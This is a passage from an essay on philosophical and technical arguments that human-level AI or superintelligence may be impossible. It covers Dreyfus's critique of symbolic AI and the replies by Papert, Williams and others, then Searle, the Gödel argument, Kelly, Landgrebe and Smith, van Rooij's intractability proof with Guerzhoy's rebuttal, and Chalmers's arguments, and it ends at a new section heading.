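The optimists, the difficulty skeptics and the agnostics mostly assumed that the right program could make a computer as intelligent as a person. Hubert Dreyfus thought no such program was possible. In the early 1960s he was teaching philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where students from the AI laboratory told him that philosophers had failed to understand intelligence for two thousand years and that the laboratory was now succeeding. His brother Stuart worked with computers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and RAND hired Hubert to assess the work of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, recounts that RAND released his report despite Newell and Simon's objections.

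Dreyfus's doubts were about digital computers, which work on exact symbols in separate steps. He accepted that a machine could be intelligent in principle, since he regarded the brain as a device that plainly produces intelligence. But he thought most further progress would need a different kind of machine, more like a brain.

### Counting out and zeroing in

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared what researchers had promised with what they had done. Simon had said in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat Newell and Simon's chess program in 35 moves. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years, but computers still couldn't choose the right word from context. Dreyfus found much the same pattern across the field, with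 early success on simple problems followed by unexpected difficulties.

He thought these difficulties had a common cause, which he explained best with chess. A player has about thirty legal moves in a typical position, so there are about 810,000 (30⁴) possible sequences of just four moves, two by each side. Newell and Simon's own evidence suggested that a human player considers fewer than a hundred positions. One player they quoted thinking aloud first noticed that an opposing rook was undefended, then worked through the moves that might exploit this. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". Computers could count out, but he didn't see how they could zero in.

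Simon believed that players search selectively, using rules of thumb, even when they don't report doing so. Dreyfus doubted this, asking why a player who could search thousands of moves unconsciously, quickly and well would stop at the rook and carry on slowly and consciously. He thought the rest of the board affected how the rook looked without the player examining the pieces one by one. He compared this to our faint awareness of a ticking clock, which we notice only when it stops.

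This is fairly persuasive about people but weaker as an argument about machines. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, who reviewed Dreyfus's first book on AI for The New York Review of Books in 1973, pointed out that "zeroing in" is ambiguous. If it means finding what matters in a position, then saying that computers can't do it only repeats the claim that they can't solve the problem. If it means the experience of seeing the board fall into a pattern, a computer may never have that experience, but nobody has shown that it needs to. Chess later supported Williams on this when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, largely by counting out on an enormous scale.

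### The four assumptions

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that AI researchers depended on four assumptions, which Brey sets out. All four concern symbolic AI, the dominant approach at the time.

The *biological* assumption is that the brain works like a computer's hardware, running a program that manipulates symbols. Dreyfus replied that brain research had produced no good evidence for this, though it hadn't disproved it either.

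The *psychological* assumption is that human thinking consists of manipulating symbols by formal rules. Dreyfus thought psychology offered no better evidence for this assumption, and that the chess player's report counted against it. He and Stuart later studied how people become experts and concluded that it is mostly beginners who rely on rules. A new chess player learns that a rook is usually worth more than a bishop, while a grandmaster has met thousands of positions and sees at a glance what to do in the current one.

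The *epistemological* assumption is that everything people know can be written as formal rules that don't depend on context. A computer could then behave intelligently by following the rules, whether or not people follow them. Williams gave the example of the planets, whose movements we can describe with differential equations although the planets don't solve any. Dreyfus objected that a rule describing what people do isn't enough to reproduce it, because whoever uses the rule must also know when it applies.

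The *ontological* assumption is that the world, as far as we can know it, consists of independent facts. If this were true, a programmer could in principle list them. Dreyfus replied that everyday things get their meaning from a situation. A carpenter at work sees a hammer as something for driving nails, but may see the same hammer as a weapon when an intruder comes in. The carpenter doesn't first see a neutral object of a certain weight and then work out a use for it.

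The epistemological assumption matters most, because researchers could give up the biological and psychological ones and continue their work. Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, didn't claim that his programs thought as people do. But every version of symbolic AI depended on someone being able to write down the knowledge its programs used.

### When does a rule apply?

Brey explains the objection with the word "hot". Suppose a programmer wants a computer to understand remarks about dinner. Under one rule, "hot" means at a high temperature, and under another it means spicy. The computer needs a third rule to choose between them, perhaps that "hot" means spicy when the subject is a peppery dish.

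That works for "This curry is hot, even for me" but fails for "The curry is hot, so give it a minute", which is about temperature. The programmer therefore adds an exception that "hot" refers to temperature if the speaker suggests waiting. Then somebody says, "The curry is hot, so wait until I've fetched the yoghurt." This speaker suggests waiting but means that the curry is spicy. People see this at once if they know that yoghurt soothes a burning mouth. The programmer can add a rule about yoghurt, but it will have exceptions too, and the computer will need some way to recognise them.

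The list of exceptions may be too long for anyone to finish. Each new rule also needs something to determine when it applies, and if that is always another rule, the process never ends.

In 1973 Minsky tried to make the task manageable with what he called "frames". A frame describes a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, and lists what is normally true of it, so that a program needs to consider only the facts in the right frame. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalled objecting that a program has to recognise that it is at a birthday party before it can use the birthday party frame. If it needs another frame to do that, it must first recognise when to use that one. Minsky had expected a few million facts to be enough for common sense, but Dreyfus thought the real difficulty had always been picking out the relevant facts, rather than storing them.

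The regress shows that rules alone can't explain how rules are applied. But that is true of computers as well as people, because a processor is built to carry out an instruction without a further rule for how to do so. Dreyfus must therefore also claim that steps this simple and rigid can never add up to a sense of what is relevant. The regress doesn't establish that, and people have such a sense even though their individual neurons don't.

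### Know-how, bodies and needs

People rarely get stuck over the curry. Dreyfus's explanation was that their understanding rests on know-how, an unstated practical grasp of situations, rather than on rules. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 article in *Daedalus* by Dreyfus and his brother, gives the example of a child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years. The child learns what to do in a vast number of particular cases, but may never acquire anything like a theory of physics. If so, researchers who tried to write down the physics of everyday life were looking for a theory that didn't exist.

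Dreyfus took this idea from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Heidegger had argued that we understand a hammer mainly by using it, and that using it involves nails, the thing we are building and the skill of hammering. In Dreyfus's view, adding "used for hammering" to a computer's list of facts doesn't capture this, because the computer still has to work out when that fact is relevant. Merleau-Ponty had described how bodily skills change what we perceive. Someone who has learned to find their way around a city usually doesn't have to look up a stored fact at each corner, because they recognize the streets and can see which way to go.

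What people find relevant also depends on what they need. Brey gives the example of a shopper who has locked her keys in her car. If she has to get home quickly, she may take a passing taxi and deal with the keys later. If she needs the car, she may notice a wire hanger lying in the street, which nobody would have put on a list of facts about driving. Her culture also affects whether she would ask a stranger for help or break her own window.

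Brey is less sure about the body, because Dreyfus didn't make clear what he was claiming. If he meant that all intelligence is spread through the body, that is implausible, since people who are paralysed or have lost limbs can still reason abstractly. He may have meant only that intelligence needs a body in order to develop. This is somewhat plausible, since children first use numbers for objects they can see and handle. But this describes how humans acquire intelligence, and a machine might acquire it another way. A machine can also have a body, which is why Dreyfus later argued that the body would have to be much like ours.

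### Papert's budget of fallacies

The fiercest reply came from Seymour Papert, who ran the MIT laboratory with Minsky. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of getting his facts wrong and of knowing too little about programming to judge what programs could do. The memo, subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies", is often unfair and sometimes very funny, but it also contains some good arguments.

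Papert's main charge was what he called the "unthinkable fallacy". Dreyfus couldn't imagine a procedure for some task, and concluded that there was none. For example, Dreyfus had written in 1965 that a computer would go round in a circle when it tried to understand a sentence, because the meaning of each word depends on the context and the context depends on the meaning of each word. Papert answered with a pair of equations:

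x + y = 101

x − y = 99

We can't find either x or y first, but we can easily solve for both together. Adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Similarly, a program might try several combinations of meanings for a whole sentence and keep the one that fits best.

This removes the circularity but not the whole problem. The two equations contain everything relevant to the answer, whereas a program reading about the curry would still need a way to discover that yoghurt matters.

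Papert also thought that Dreyfus compared computers with people who don't exist, a mistake he called the "superhuman human fallacy". Dreyfus had imagined someone betting on a horse race. The horses' form isn't enough to pick the winner, because one horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or its jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. The list of such facts has no obvious end, so a computer would have to leave something out, and Dreyfus concluded that it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that any gambler leaves things out too, and sometimes does worse than another gambler. The unlimited number of possibly relevant facts shows that a computer can't be infallible, but not that it can't be as good as a person.

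Papert was particularly hard on Dreyfus's sense of scale. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore every possibility to a depth of as many as twenty moves, and that this explained why checkers was easier than chess. With about seven legal moves at each turn, there are 7²⁰, or roughly 80 million billion, sequences of that length, and a computer checking a million of them every second would need about 2,500 years. Papert complained that Dreyfus's theory took account of "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". The complaint mattered because Dreyfus was drawing conclusions about all digital computers from the very small ones of his day, without asking what a machine a million times larger could do.

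Papert had also arranged a game between Dreyfus and a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus had said in his RAND paper that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". He protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. But he had also written that the boundary of what computers could do was near. Papert argued that if Greenblatt's program counted as significant progress, the boundary was further away than Dreyfus had thought, and if it didn't, Dreyfus was asking computers to do better than most people can.

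### Did anyone answer the main objection?

Papert was right that a failure to find rules doesn't show that there are none. He gave the example of integration, which took mathematicians centuries to define properly. But the lack of a proof that something is impossible is also a poor reason to expect it. Papert expected intelligence to come from a large body of knowledge and operations on it, so he thought the main limits on progress were money and skilled people.

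Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, came close to testing this. Lenat's team set out to write down more than a million pieces of common sense, such as that unsupported objects fall. Brey reported in 2001 that Cyc might improve various kinds of software, but that nobody still expected it to solve machine translation. This is decent evidence that Dreyfus was right about writing common sense down by hand, but much weaker evidence about whether a computer could acquire it by some other method.

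Dreyfus's main objection was that nobody can divide the context of human action into separate elements. Newell later called this a "nonissue" for AI, in a history of the field that Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote, but admitted that AI researchers' published replies had "simply not engaged" it.

Bernard Williams addressed Dreyfus's regress argument in The New York Review of Books. He accepted that the regress of rules ends in facts about human life, such as what people catch on to and how they carry on from an example. But he saw no reason why these facts couldn't be explained. They might be facts about a particular culture or about human biology, and Dreyfus hadn't said which. Until someone showed why scientists couldn't understand them, it would be unclear why a programmer couldn't build them, or a rough version of them, into a machine.

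Williams also thought that Dreyfus had conceded more than he realised. Dreyfus accepted that humans are physical systems, and that people might one day build an intelligent artificial organism. He thought it would have to be analogue, meaning that it would work with continuously varying quantities instead of separate steps. But he also said that a digital computer can model any analogue system that has been described precisely enough. So if engineers understood such an organism well enough to build it, they could probably simulate it on a digital computer. Dreyfus could reply that this would be nothing like the AI of his day, whose researchers wanted to write down what people know, not copy a nervous system. That is true, and it defends his criticism of them, but not the claim that digital computers have a limit that other machines lack.

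### Would a neural network generalize as we do?

The epistemological assumption doesn't apply to neural networks in the same way, because nobody has to write down rules about the world for them. The Dreyfus brothers welcomed this, writing in their *Daedalus* article that networks might show that people can behave intelligently without a theory of the world. They also thought that researchers had abandoned networks too early, partly because of a 1969 book in which Minsky and Papert proved that the simplest kind of network had severe limits. Many readers wrongly took this to cover networks with more layers.

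But the brothers suspected that the problem of common sense would return in another form. Their argument begins with the fact that a useful network has to generalize, which means responding correctly to new examples of the same type as the ones it learned from. The difficulty is in deciding what counts as the same type. Intelligence tests, for instance, often ask people to continue a sequence such as 2, 4, 8. Most people say 16, because each number is double the one before, but 14 is also a good answer, since the differences are then 2, 4 and 6. Both answers fit the three numbers, and people agree on 16 mainly because they share a sense of which continuation is simple.

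A network that answered 14 might have generalized, but by a different rule from the one its designer had in mind. The designer can prevent this by limiting the kinds of rule the network can learn, so that given enough examples, it will learn the intended one. But Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that the good sense then belongs to the designer, and that the network won't be able to adapt when the context changes. To generalize from its own experience as people do, it would have to share our sense of what is appropriate. They thought this meant sharing our needs, desires and emotions, and having a humanlike body that can move and be injured in the ways ours can. It might also have to resemble the brain in size and structure.

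The first part of the argument is correct, and it isn't special to neural networks. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, so anything that learns must favour some rules over others. The step from there to needs and a body is much less certain. Evolution and upbringing gave people their preferences, but a designer might find another source for them. A network could learn from a very large number of human judgements, for instance, and pick up our sense of what is reasonable without having our reasons for it. (Language models, which learn from human writing, later made this more than a theoretical possibility.)

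The strength of the brothers' argument also depends on the task. Brey asks how someone who has only ever eaten apples indoors could know that apples are edible outdoors. The correct answer depends on facts about the world, so a network with very strange preferences could still be right. With jokes, manners or the meaning of a hint, human judgement is the standard, and a learner who doesn't share it is more likely to go wrong. The argument is therefore stronger for these tasks. Superintelligence would have to be good at both kinds, but it wouldn't have to reach its answers the way humans do.

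### The robots that took his advice

By the 1980s some AI researchers had started building systems that fitted Dreyfus's ideas better. His 2007 article is mostly about why these disappointed him too. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks made robots that kept checking their sensors instead of using an internal description of their surroundings, so they had no stored facts that could go out of date. Dreyfus called this an important advance, but said the robots were like ants because they responded only to a few fixed features of their environment.

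Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi dealt with each block according to its role at that moment, such as being close enough to kick, which is a little like Heidegger's carpenter treating a hammer as something to hammer with. But the programmers had decided in advance what could matter in the game, and Pengi learned nothing from playing. Dreyfus thought Brooks and Agre had avoided the problem of relevance without solving it.

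Dreyfus was more hopeful about the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who recorded activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that deals with smell. Freeman found that every neuron there took part in recognising every smell the rabbit knew. The overall pattern of activity depended more on what the smell meant to the rabbit, for example as food, than on its chemistry. When the rabbit learned a new smell, the patterns for all the others shifted slightly. Dreyfus thought this suggested how a brain could respond directly to what matters, without first collecting neutral facts and then picking out the relevant ones.

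Freeman studied smell in rabbits, and his findings are far from explaining how someone understands a remark about yoghurt. But they do show what Dreyfus would have accepted as a start. Dreyfus then asked whether a digital computer could model a brain that worked like this. In 1965 he had written as if researchers would have to give up digital computers to make significant progress towards intelligence.

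### Right about the obstacles, wrong about the limits

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues assessed five famous predictions, including the 1965 paper. They found that Dreyfus had been remarkably prescient about the obstacles, and often right for the right reasons. He had seen that ambiguity and context would cause serious trouble for computers, that people recognise objects by processes they aren't aware of, and that the enthusiasm of 1965 would fade.

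Dreyfus was overconfident about the limits of digital computers. He had written that nothing could then be done "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent", and that in the long run researchers should think about machines that weren't digital. By 2014 digital computers could beat anyone at chess, win *Jeopardy!* and translate most passages at least understandably. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Dreyfus hadn't foreseen that researchers would find new methods. The translation programs of 2014, for example, mostly learned from large collections of existing translations, which let them make progress on a problem he had correctly called very hard for handwritten rules.

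Dreyfus later said he had never claimed AI was impossible. Armstrong and his coauthors set this aside and judged what he wrote in 1965, which seems the fair way to judge a prediction.

Armstrong and colleagues compared Dreyfus with the scientists who had proposed the first conference on AI, held at Dartmouth College in 1956. Those scientists, who included Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that ten people working for a summer could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. They seemed far better qualified than a philosopher with no background in computing, but they turned out to be much less accurate. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the researchers of 1965 should have allowed for the possibility that Dreyfus was partly right, and watched to see whether the cycle of success and disappointment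 continued. They didn't conclude that people should trust outsiders, whose predictions are usually wrong.

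## The case that superintelligence may never arrive

Dreyfus addressed the singularity in a 2012 article, reviving an objection from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In the 1960s, Bar-Hillel saw AI researchers treat a few promising early programs as good reason to expect complete success, and he called this the "first-step fallacy". Dreyfus compared it to climbing a hill and concluding that anyone who keeps going will reach the sky.

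He told the history of the field as a series of such hills. Newell and Simon's programs solved puzzles but did little else. Minsky predicted in 1968, as Dreyfus had recalled in his 2007 article, that computers like HAL in the film *2001* would exist within a generation. Lenat's Cyc was supposed to supply the common sense that earlier programs lacked. Rodney Brooks went from insect-like robots to Cog, which had a humanlike head and arms. By Dreyfus's account, Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum.

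Dreyfus drew conclusions of very different strength from this history. The weakest, that early success doesn't prove a project will succeed in the end, is plainly true, but early success can still be evidence. Suppose we give a new method a 30 percent chance of leading to human-level AI. A method that can get there would pass some early test 90 percent of the time, and a dead end would pass it 60 percent of the time. If the method passes, its chance rises only to 39 percent, because dead ends usually pass too. If a dead end would pass only 10 percent of the time, passing raises the chance to 79 percent. So the important question about any early success is how often a dead end would have achieved it, and the researchers Dreyfus criticised seldom asked that.

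Dreyfus also wrote that there was no reason to think we were making progress towards AI. His history supports this for the methods he describes, most of which failed on problems that required everyday common sense. But whether a step counts as progress depends on what it leads to, and people often learn that only afterwards. Neither past failures nor past successes settle how the next method will perform.

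Dreyfus stopped slightly short of concluding that AI is impossible, writing that there was no reason to think it was even possible. His hill analogy can't support the stronger conclusion, because it relies on our already knowing that hills don't reach the sky. Someone on the bottom rung of a ladder to the roof has also taken only a first step, but the roof is within reach. We need a separate argument about the goal to know whether AI researchers are more like the person on the hill or the one on the ladder. Dreyfus himself had supplied an argument that AI is possible when he accepted that the brain is a device that produces intelligence.

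Dreyfus tried to explain why people believed in the singularity on such poor evidence. He wrote that hard-headed materialists desperately want a world where their bodies don't grow old and die, and that they hope to become information, as a book does when Google scans it. He suggested that we should face our finite, bodily lives instead, and perhaps even enjoy them. In a lecture at Gresham College in London, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) argued instead that science fiction had helped to revive the idea of superintelligence in Bostrom's book. Either account may explain some people's confidence, but not whether the belief is true. Dreyfus's account also hardly fits Bill Joy, who expected intelligent robots and dreaded them.

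### Searle and the machine that understands nothing

In his best-known argument, from 1980, John Searle imagined a man in a room who can't read Chinese. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols in a rulebook and passes back the symbols it prescribes. The people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer does what the man does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. As New Savanna (2017) puts it, the room has "all syntax, no semantics", meaning that it handles the shapes of symbols but not what they mean.

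Searle applied this to superintelligence in 2014, when he reviewed Bostrom's book for The New York Review of Books. He distinguished things that exist regardless of what anyone thinks, such as a person's consciousness, from things that exist only relative to an observer. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* gives his example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and prints 4. In Searle's view, the output is only a mark until a human reads it as a number, so the machine isn't computing anything by itself. Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (2014) quotes Searle's conclusion that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and so would not rise up and kill us.

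Even if computers can't have intentions, it doesn't follow that they are harmless. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes Searle's assurance that there is no danger of "super intelligent computers intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us". But a heat-seeking missile has no intentions in Searle's sense, and it can still kill a pilot. Levine's summary, *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, reports that Searle did allow that people could misuse computers as they misuse other tools. But a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal very competently could also do harm that nobody intended. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) credits Searle with exposing real ambiguities in the way people talk about minds, but criticizes his review for barely addressing Bostrom's ideas.

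Searle also assumes in his thought experiment that the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker, so it can't show that a machine could never do so. If he is right, a machine might still be superintelligent without understanding anything.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem Kurt Gödel had published in 1931 shows we are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the idea at length. The theorem applies to any set of axioms and rules, F, that can handle basic arithmetic and whose theorems a computer could list one by one. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that means, in effect, "F does not prove this sentence". If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then F can't prove G, and so G is true.

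Lucas and Penrose pointed out that we can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, while a computer limited to F can never prove it. We can do the same for any other computer by constructing a G for it. They concluded that no computer can match everything a human mathematician can do.

The usual reply is that we know only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To outdo the machine, we have to know that F is consistent. We may feel sure of this for a simple system, although the logician Gottlob Frege felt sure about his own axioms until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. A program that reproduced all of a mathematician's thinking would be far too complicated for anyone to inspect and declare consistent. It might well be inconsistent, since mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves.

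Even if the argument is sound, it rules out less than it seems to. Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Michael Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that on Penrose's view human thought may still be a kind of computation, but one that no ordinary computer can perform. In that case engineers might build a machine that uses the same processes. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, makes this reply to Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus, since a superintelligence need not be a digital computer. And a machine that could never prove its own G might still be better than us at medicine, engineering and almost all of mathematics.

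### Kelly's missing ladder

Kevin Kelly, who had said that the singularity is always near, attacked the idea of superintelligence itself in 2017. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he objected to drawing intelligence as a ladder, with a mouse near the bottom, a genius higher up and AI about to pass the genius. He argued that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but nobody thinks squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly concluded that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

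He accepted that machines would exceed us in many of these dimensions, as calculators already do, but he denied that any one machine would exceed us in all of them. Engineers can't optimise everything at once, and after two centuries of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* answers Kelly's objection to the ladder with an example from baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit. Every major-league centre fielder does each of these better than the blogger who wrote the reply, so we don't need to combine the skills into one score to see who is the better player. We can compare a machine with people in the same way, one domain at a time. The definition of ASI needs only that sort of comparison, so Kelly's objection doesn't undermine it.

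His point about trade-offs is more serious, since it would explain why no machine is ever best at everything. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel endorsed Kelly's list in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence is a free lunch*. But a trade-off only limits what can be done with fixed resources. Suppose a brain has 10 units to divide between two skills. It can put 5 into each, or 9 into one and 1 into the other. A machine with 100 units can put 50 into each and beat every such brain at both. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues along these lines that the trade-offs in human cognition come from our being evolved organisms and need not limit machines. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, while a data centre has neither limit. Software is also much easier to combine than machinery, because a program can pass a question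 to whichever specialised program answers it best.

Kelly also suspected that silicon could never think quite as we do. Any computer can imitate any other given unlimited time and memory, but real computers have neither, so he expected very humanlike thought to require very humanlike tissue. He observed that it would then be cheaper to make a human, which takes nine months. Tim Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), similarly complains that people who debate AGI overlook the physical reality of computation. Physical limits may well rule out particular designs, but they can't rule out human-level intelligence altogether, since brains are subject to them too. A superintelligence also wouldn't have to think like a human, any more than an aeroplane has to flap its wings. Kelly makes this comparison himself and regards the strangeness of machine minds as their main value.

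Kelly also asked believers in superintelligence what evidence they had that humans are not already at the limit of intelligence. Chalmers had addressed this possibility seven years earlier, writing that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the maximum just recently. He had also described an intelligence explosion without assuming a single scale of intelligence. Such an explosion requires an ability, such as programming, that lets a system build others with more of that ability. The abilities we care about, such as doing science, must also increase along with it. It is still an open question whether they would, and Kelly's article is most useful as a reason to keep investigating this.

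### Systems too complex to model

In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith made perhaps the most ambitious argument of this kind. They hold that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system in their surroundings. Such a system constantly takes in energy, changes its own parts and how they interact, and behaves differently in each new context. We have good mathematical models of simpler systems, such as the planets, but they argue that no mathematics can model a system like this well enough to predict what it will do. Because a computer can run only what someone can express mathematically, they conclude that it can never have general intelligence.

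The skeptics' argument about prediction is well founded. Nobody will ever predict exactly what a particular person will say next month, because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. If an error of a thousandth of a degree doubles every two days, it exceeds a whole degree in twenty days, and measuring a thousand times more precisely delays this by only another twenty.

But an intelligent machine doesn't have to predict what a particular person will do. A weather simulation can't predict whether it will rain in Leeds on a given day next month, yet it can produce weather that behaves much as real weather does. Similarly, a machine could answer a question sensibly without answering exactly as you would. Chalmers requires a simulated brain to reproduce only approximate patterns of behaviour.

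Landgrebe and Smith have a better argument against machines that learn from examples. If human life keeps producing new kinds of situations, past data will never be a fair sample of the future, and a system that has learned from that data may fail when a new kind arises. That is a good reason to expect failures, but it applies to people too, since we also meet the future with only what evolution and experience have given us. To show that machines must do worse, Landgrebe and Smith need to identify something in us that copes with novelty and that no computation could supply, which returns them to Dreyfus's problem of relevance.

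### A proof that learning can't get there?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, offered a mathematical proof, which the other skeptics lacked. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a humanlike AI by machine learning. They gave her perfect data, with as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them, and any learning method that anyone could ever invent. She had to meet only a very low standard.

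Let *n* be the number of binary digits it takes to describe a situation, *B* the set of possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation *s*. A program that picks at random behaves like a human in a share |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| of cases. If there are 16 possible behaviours and 4 would be human, that is 25 percent. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

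Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

where ε(*n*) is a small margin that may shrink as situations get more complex, though not too quickly. She doesn't even have to succeed every time she tries. Van Rooij and colleagues argued that this task is nevertheless intractable, meaning that the resources it needs grow so fast with *n* that nobody could complete it for situations as complex as those of real life.

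Their proof uses a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. Someone gives you a source of examples and promises that either some short, efficient program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. You have to say which is true. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her task. You could run it on the puzzle's examples several times and test each program it produced on fresh ones. If any program beat chance, you would answer "perfect", and if none did after enough attempts, you would answer "chance". Her method would solve the puzzle quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so she can't have such a method.

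The gap in the argument is in the examples. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, while the puzzle's examples can come from almost any source that a computer can sample quickly, including sources built like secret codes. A method might learn human behaviour very well and fail on the codes without any contradiction. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no method can quickly learn *every* such source, which computer scientists had long believed.

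Guerzhoy shows how much the proof would otherwise exclude. Every step still works if we replace "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs", yet neural networks learned to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. The proof would even rule out a program learning whether a picture is brighter or darker than average. When *n* is only 100, there are more than 10³⁰ possible situations, and a learner that saw a billion every second for the age of the universe would see fewer than one in a thousand of them. Learning would be hopeless if there were no pattern to find, but brightness has a very simple pattern, so a handful of examples is enough.

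Human behaviour has patterns too, and a learner's built-in preferences, which researchers call inductive biases, can happen to suit them. Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by showing that some important part of human behaviour is as hard to learn as a code, but Guerzhoy warns that this part would have to be worth learning. Neither a program nor a person could learn to predict the messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key, and nobody would call the person unintelligent for failing. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning will succeed. The journal that had published the original proof published his reply in 2026.

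Van Rooij and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that thinking is a form of computation and that a humanlike machine is therefore possible in principle. They deny that it is feasible "within the next few decades or so", which is a weaker claim than "never", and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. They call existing systems "decoys" and say that anyone who finds one very humanlike hasn't tested it critically enough. This makes their claim rather hard to test, because they can attribute any success to a test that was too easy. The theorem also concerns machines that behave as humans do, whereas a superintelligence that chose better moves, proofs and treatments than people do would imitate them badly.

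### Two arguments that it is possible

Chalmers defended the possibility of human-level AI with two arguments of his own. One concerns copying the brain:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will be able to emulate this machine, meaning simulate it closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.
3. If we do, there will be human-level AI.

The argument is useful because skeptics have to say which step they think is wrong. Lucas denies that the brain is a machine in the relevant sense. Chalmers reads Dreyfus and Penrose as denying that any computer could emulate it, and answers them with the point about other kinds of machine. Searle accepts the emulation but denies that it would have a mind, so Chalmers defines intelligence by behaviour for this argument. The remaining objection is that something non-physical helps to steer the brain and that nobody could copy it. Chalmers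 is sympathetic to the idea that consciousness isn't physical, but sees little evidence for this stronger claim.

Step 2 is the weakest. Chalmers supports it by saying computers can simulate physical processes as closely as we like. Some philosophers dispute this for processes at the smallest scale, and a simulation that is possible in principle may need a computer nobody could build. He allows plenty of time, concluding only that human-level AI will come within centuries.

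His other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. This is probably the best reason to doubt that there is a permanent barrier, because it rests on something that has happened. But it is much weaker evidence about how hard the task is, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however many other planets failed. We therefore can't infer from our own case whether evolution usually produces intelligence or was extremely lucky here.

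Guerzhoy (2026) raises a problem for people who think that producing humanlike language is computationally intractable. A physical process on Earth produced speakers. If the task is intractable, either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or computer scientists are wrong about which problems are intractable. Guerzhoy finds the second easier to believe. It may be easier still to give up the assumption that the task is intractable.

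Chalmers's two arguments support human-level AI but not superintelligence. To get from one to the other, he needs a method that people can improve. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but, as he notes, people can't make cleverer babies by getting better at it. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since a perfect copy of an average brain would have only average intelligence. Chalmers thought that learning programs and artificial evolution would be easier to improve, and that emulated researchers on fast computers could help find a better method.

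Chalmers then listed what might still stop the process. Intelligence itself might have limits, or each generation of machines might improve on the last by less and less. Machines might also improve some of their own abilities without improving the ones we care about. Or there might be "defeaters", his word for whatever stops people or machines from using abilities they have. War or some other disaster could halt research, people could lose interest, and governments could forbid the work. Chalmers thought a lack of will, or deliberate prevention, was the most likely of these. When he discussed it with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government wouldn't try to prevent AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

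Chalmers thought software was the main difficulty in building human-level AI and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat more than even.

### What "never" would require

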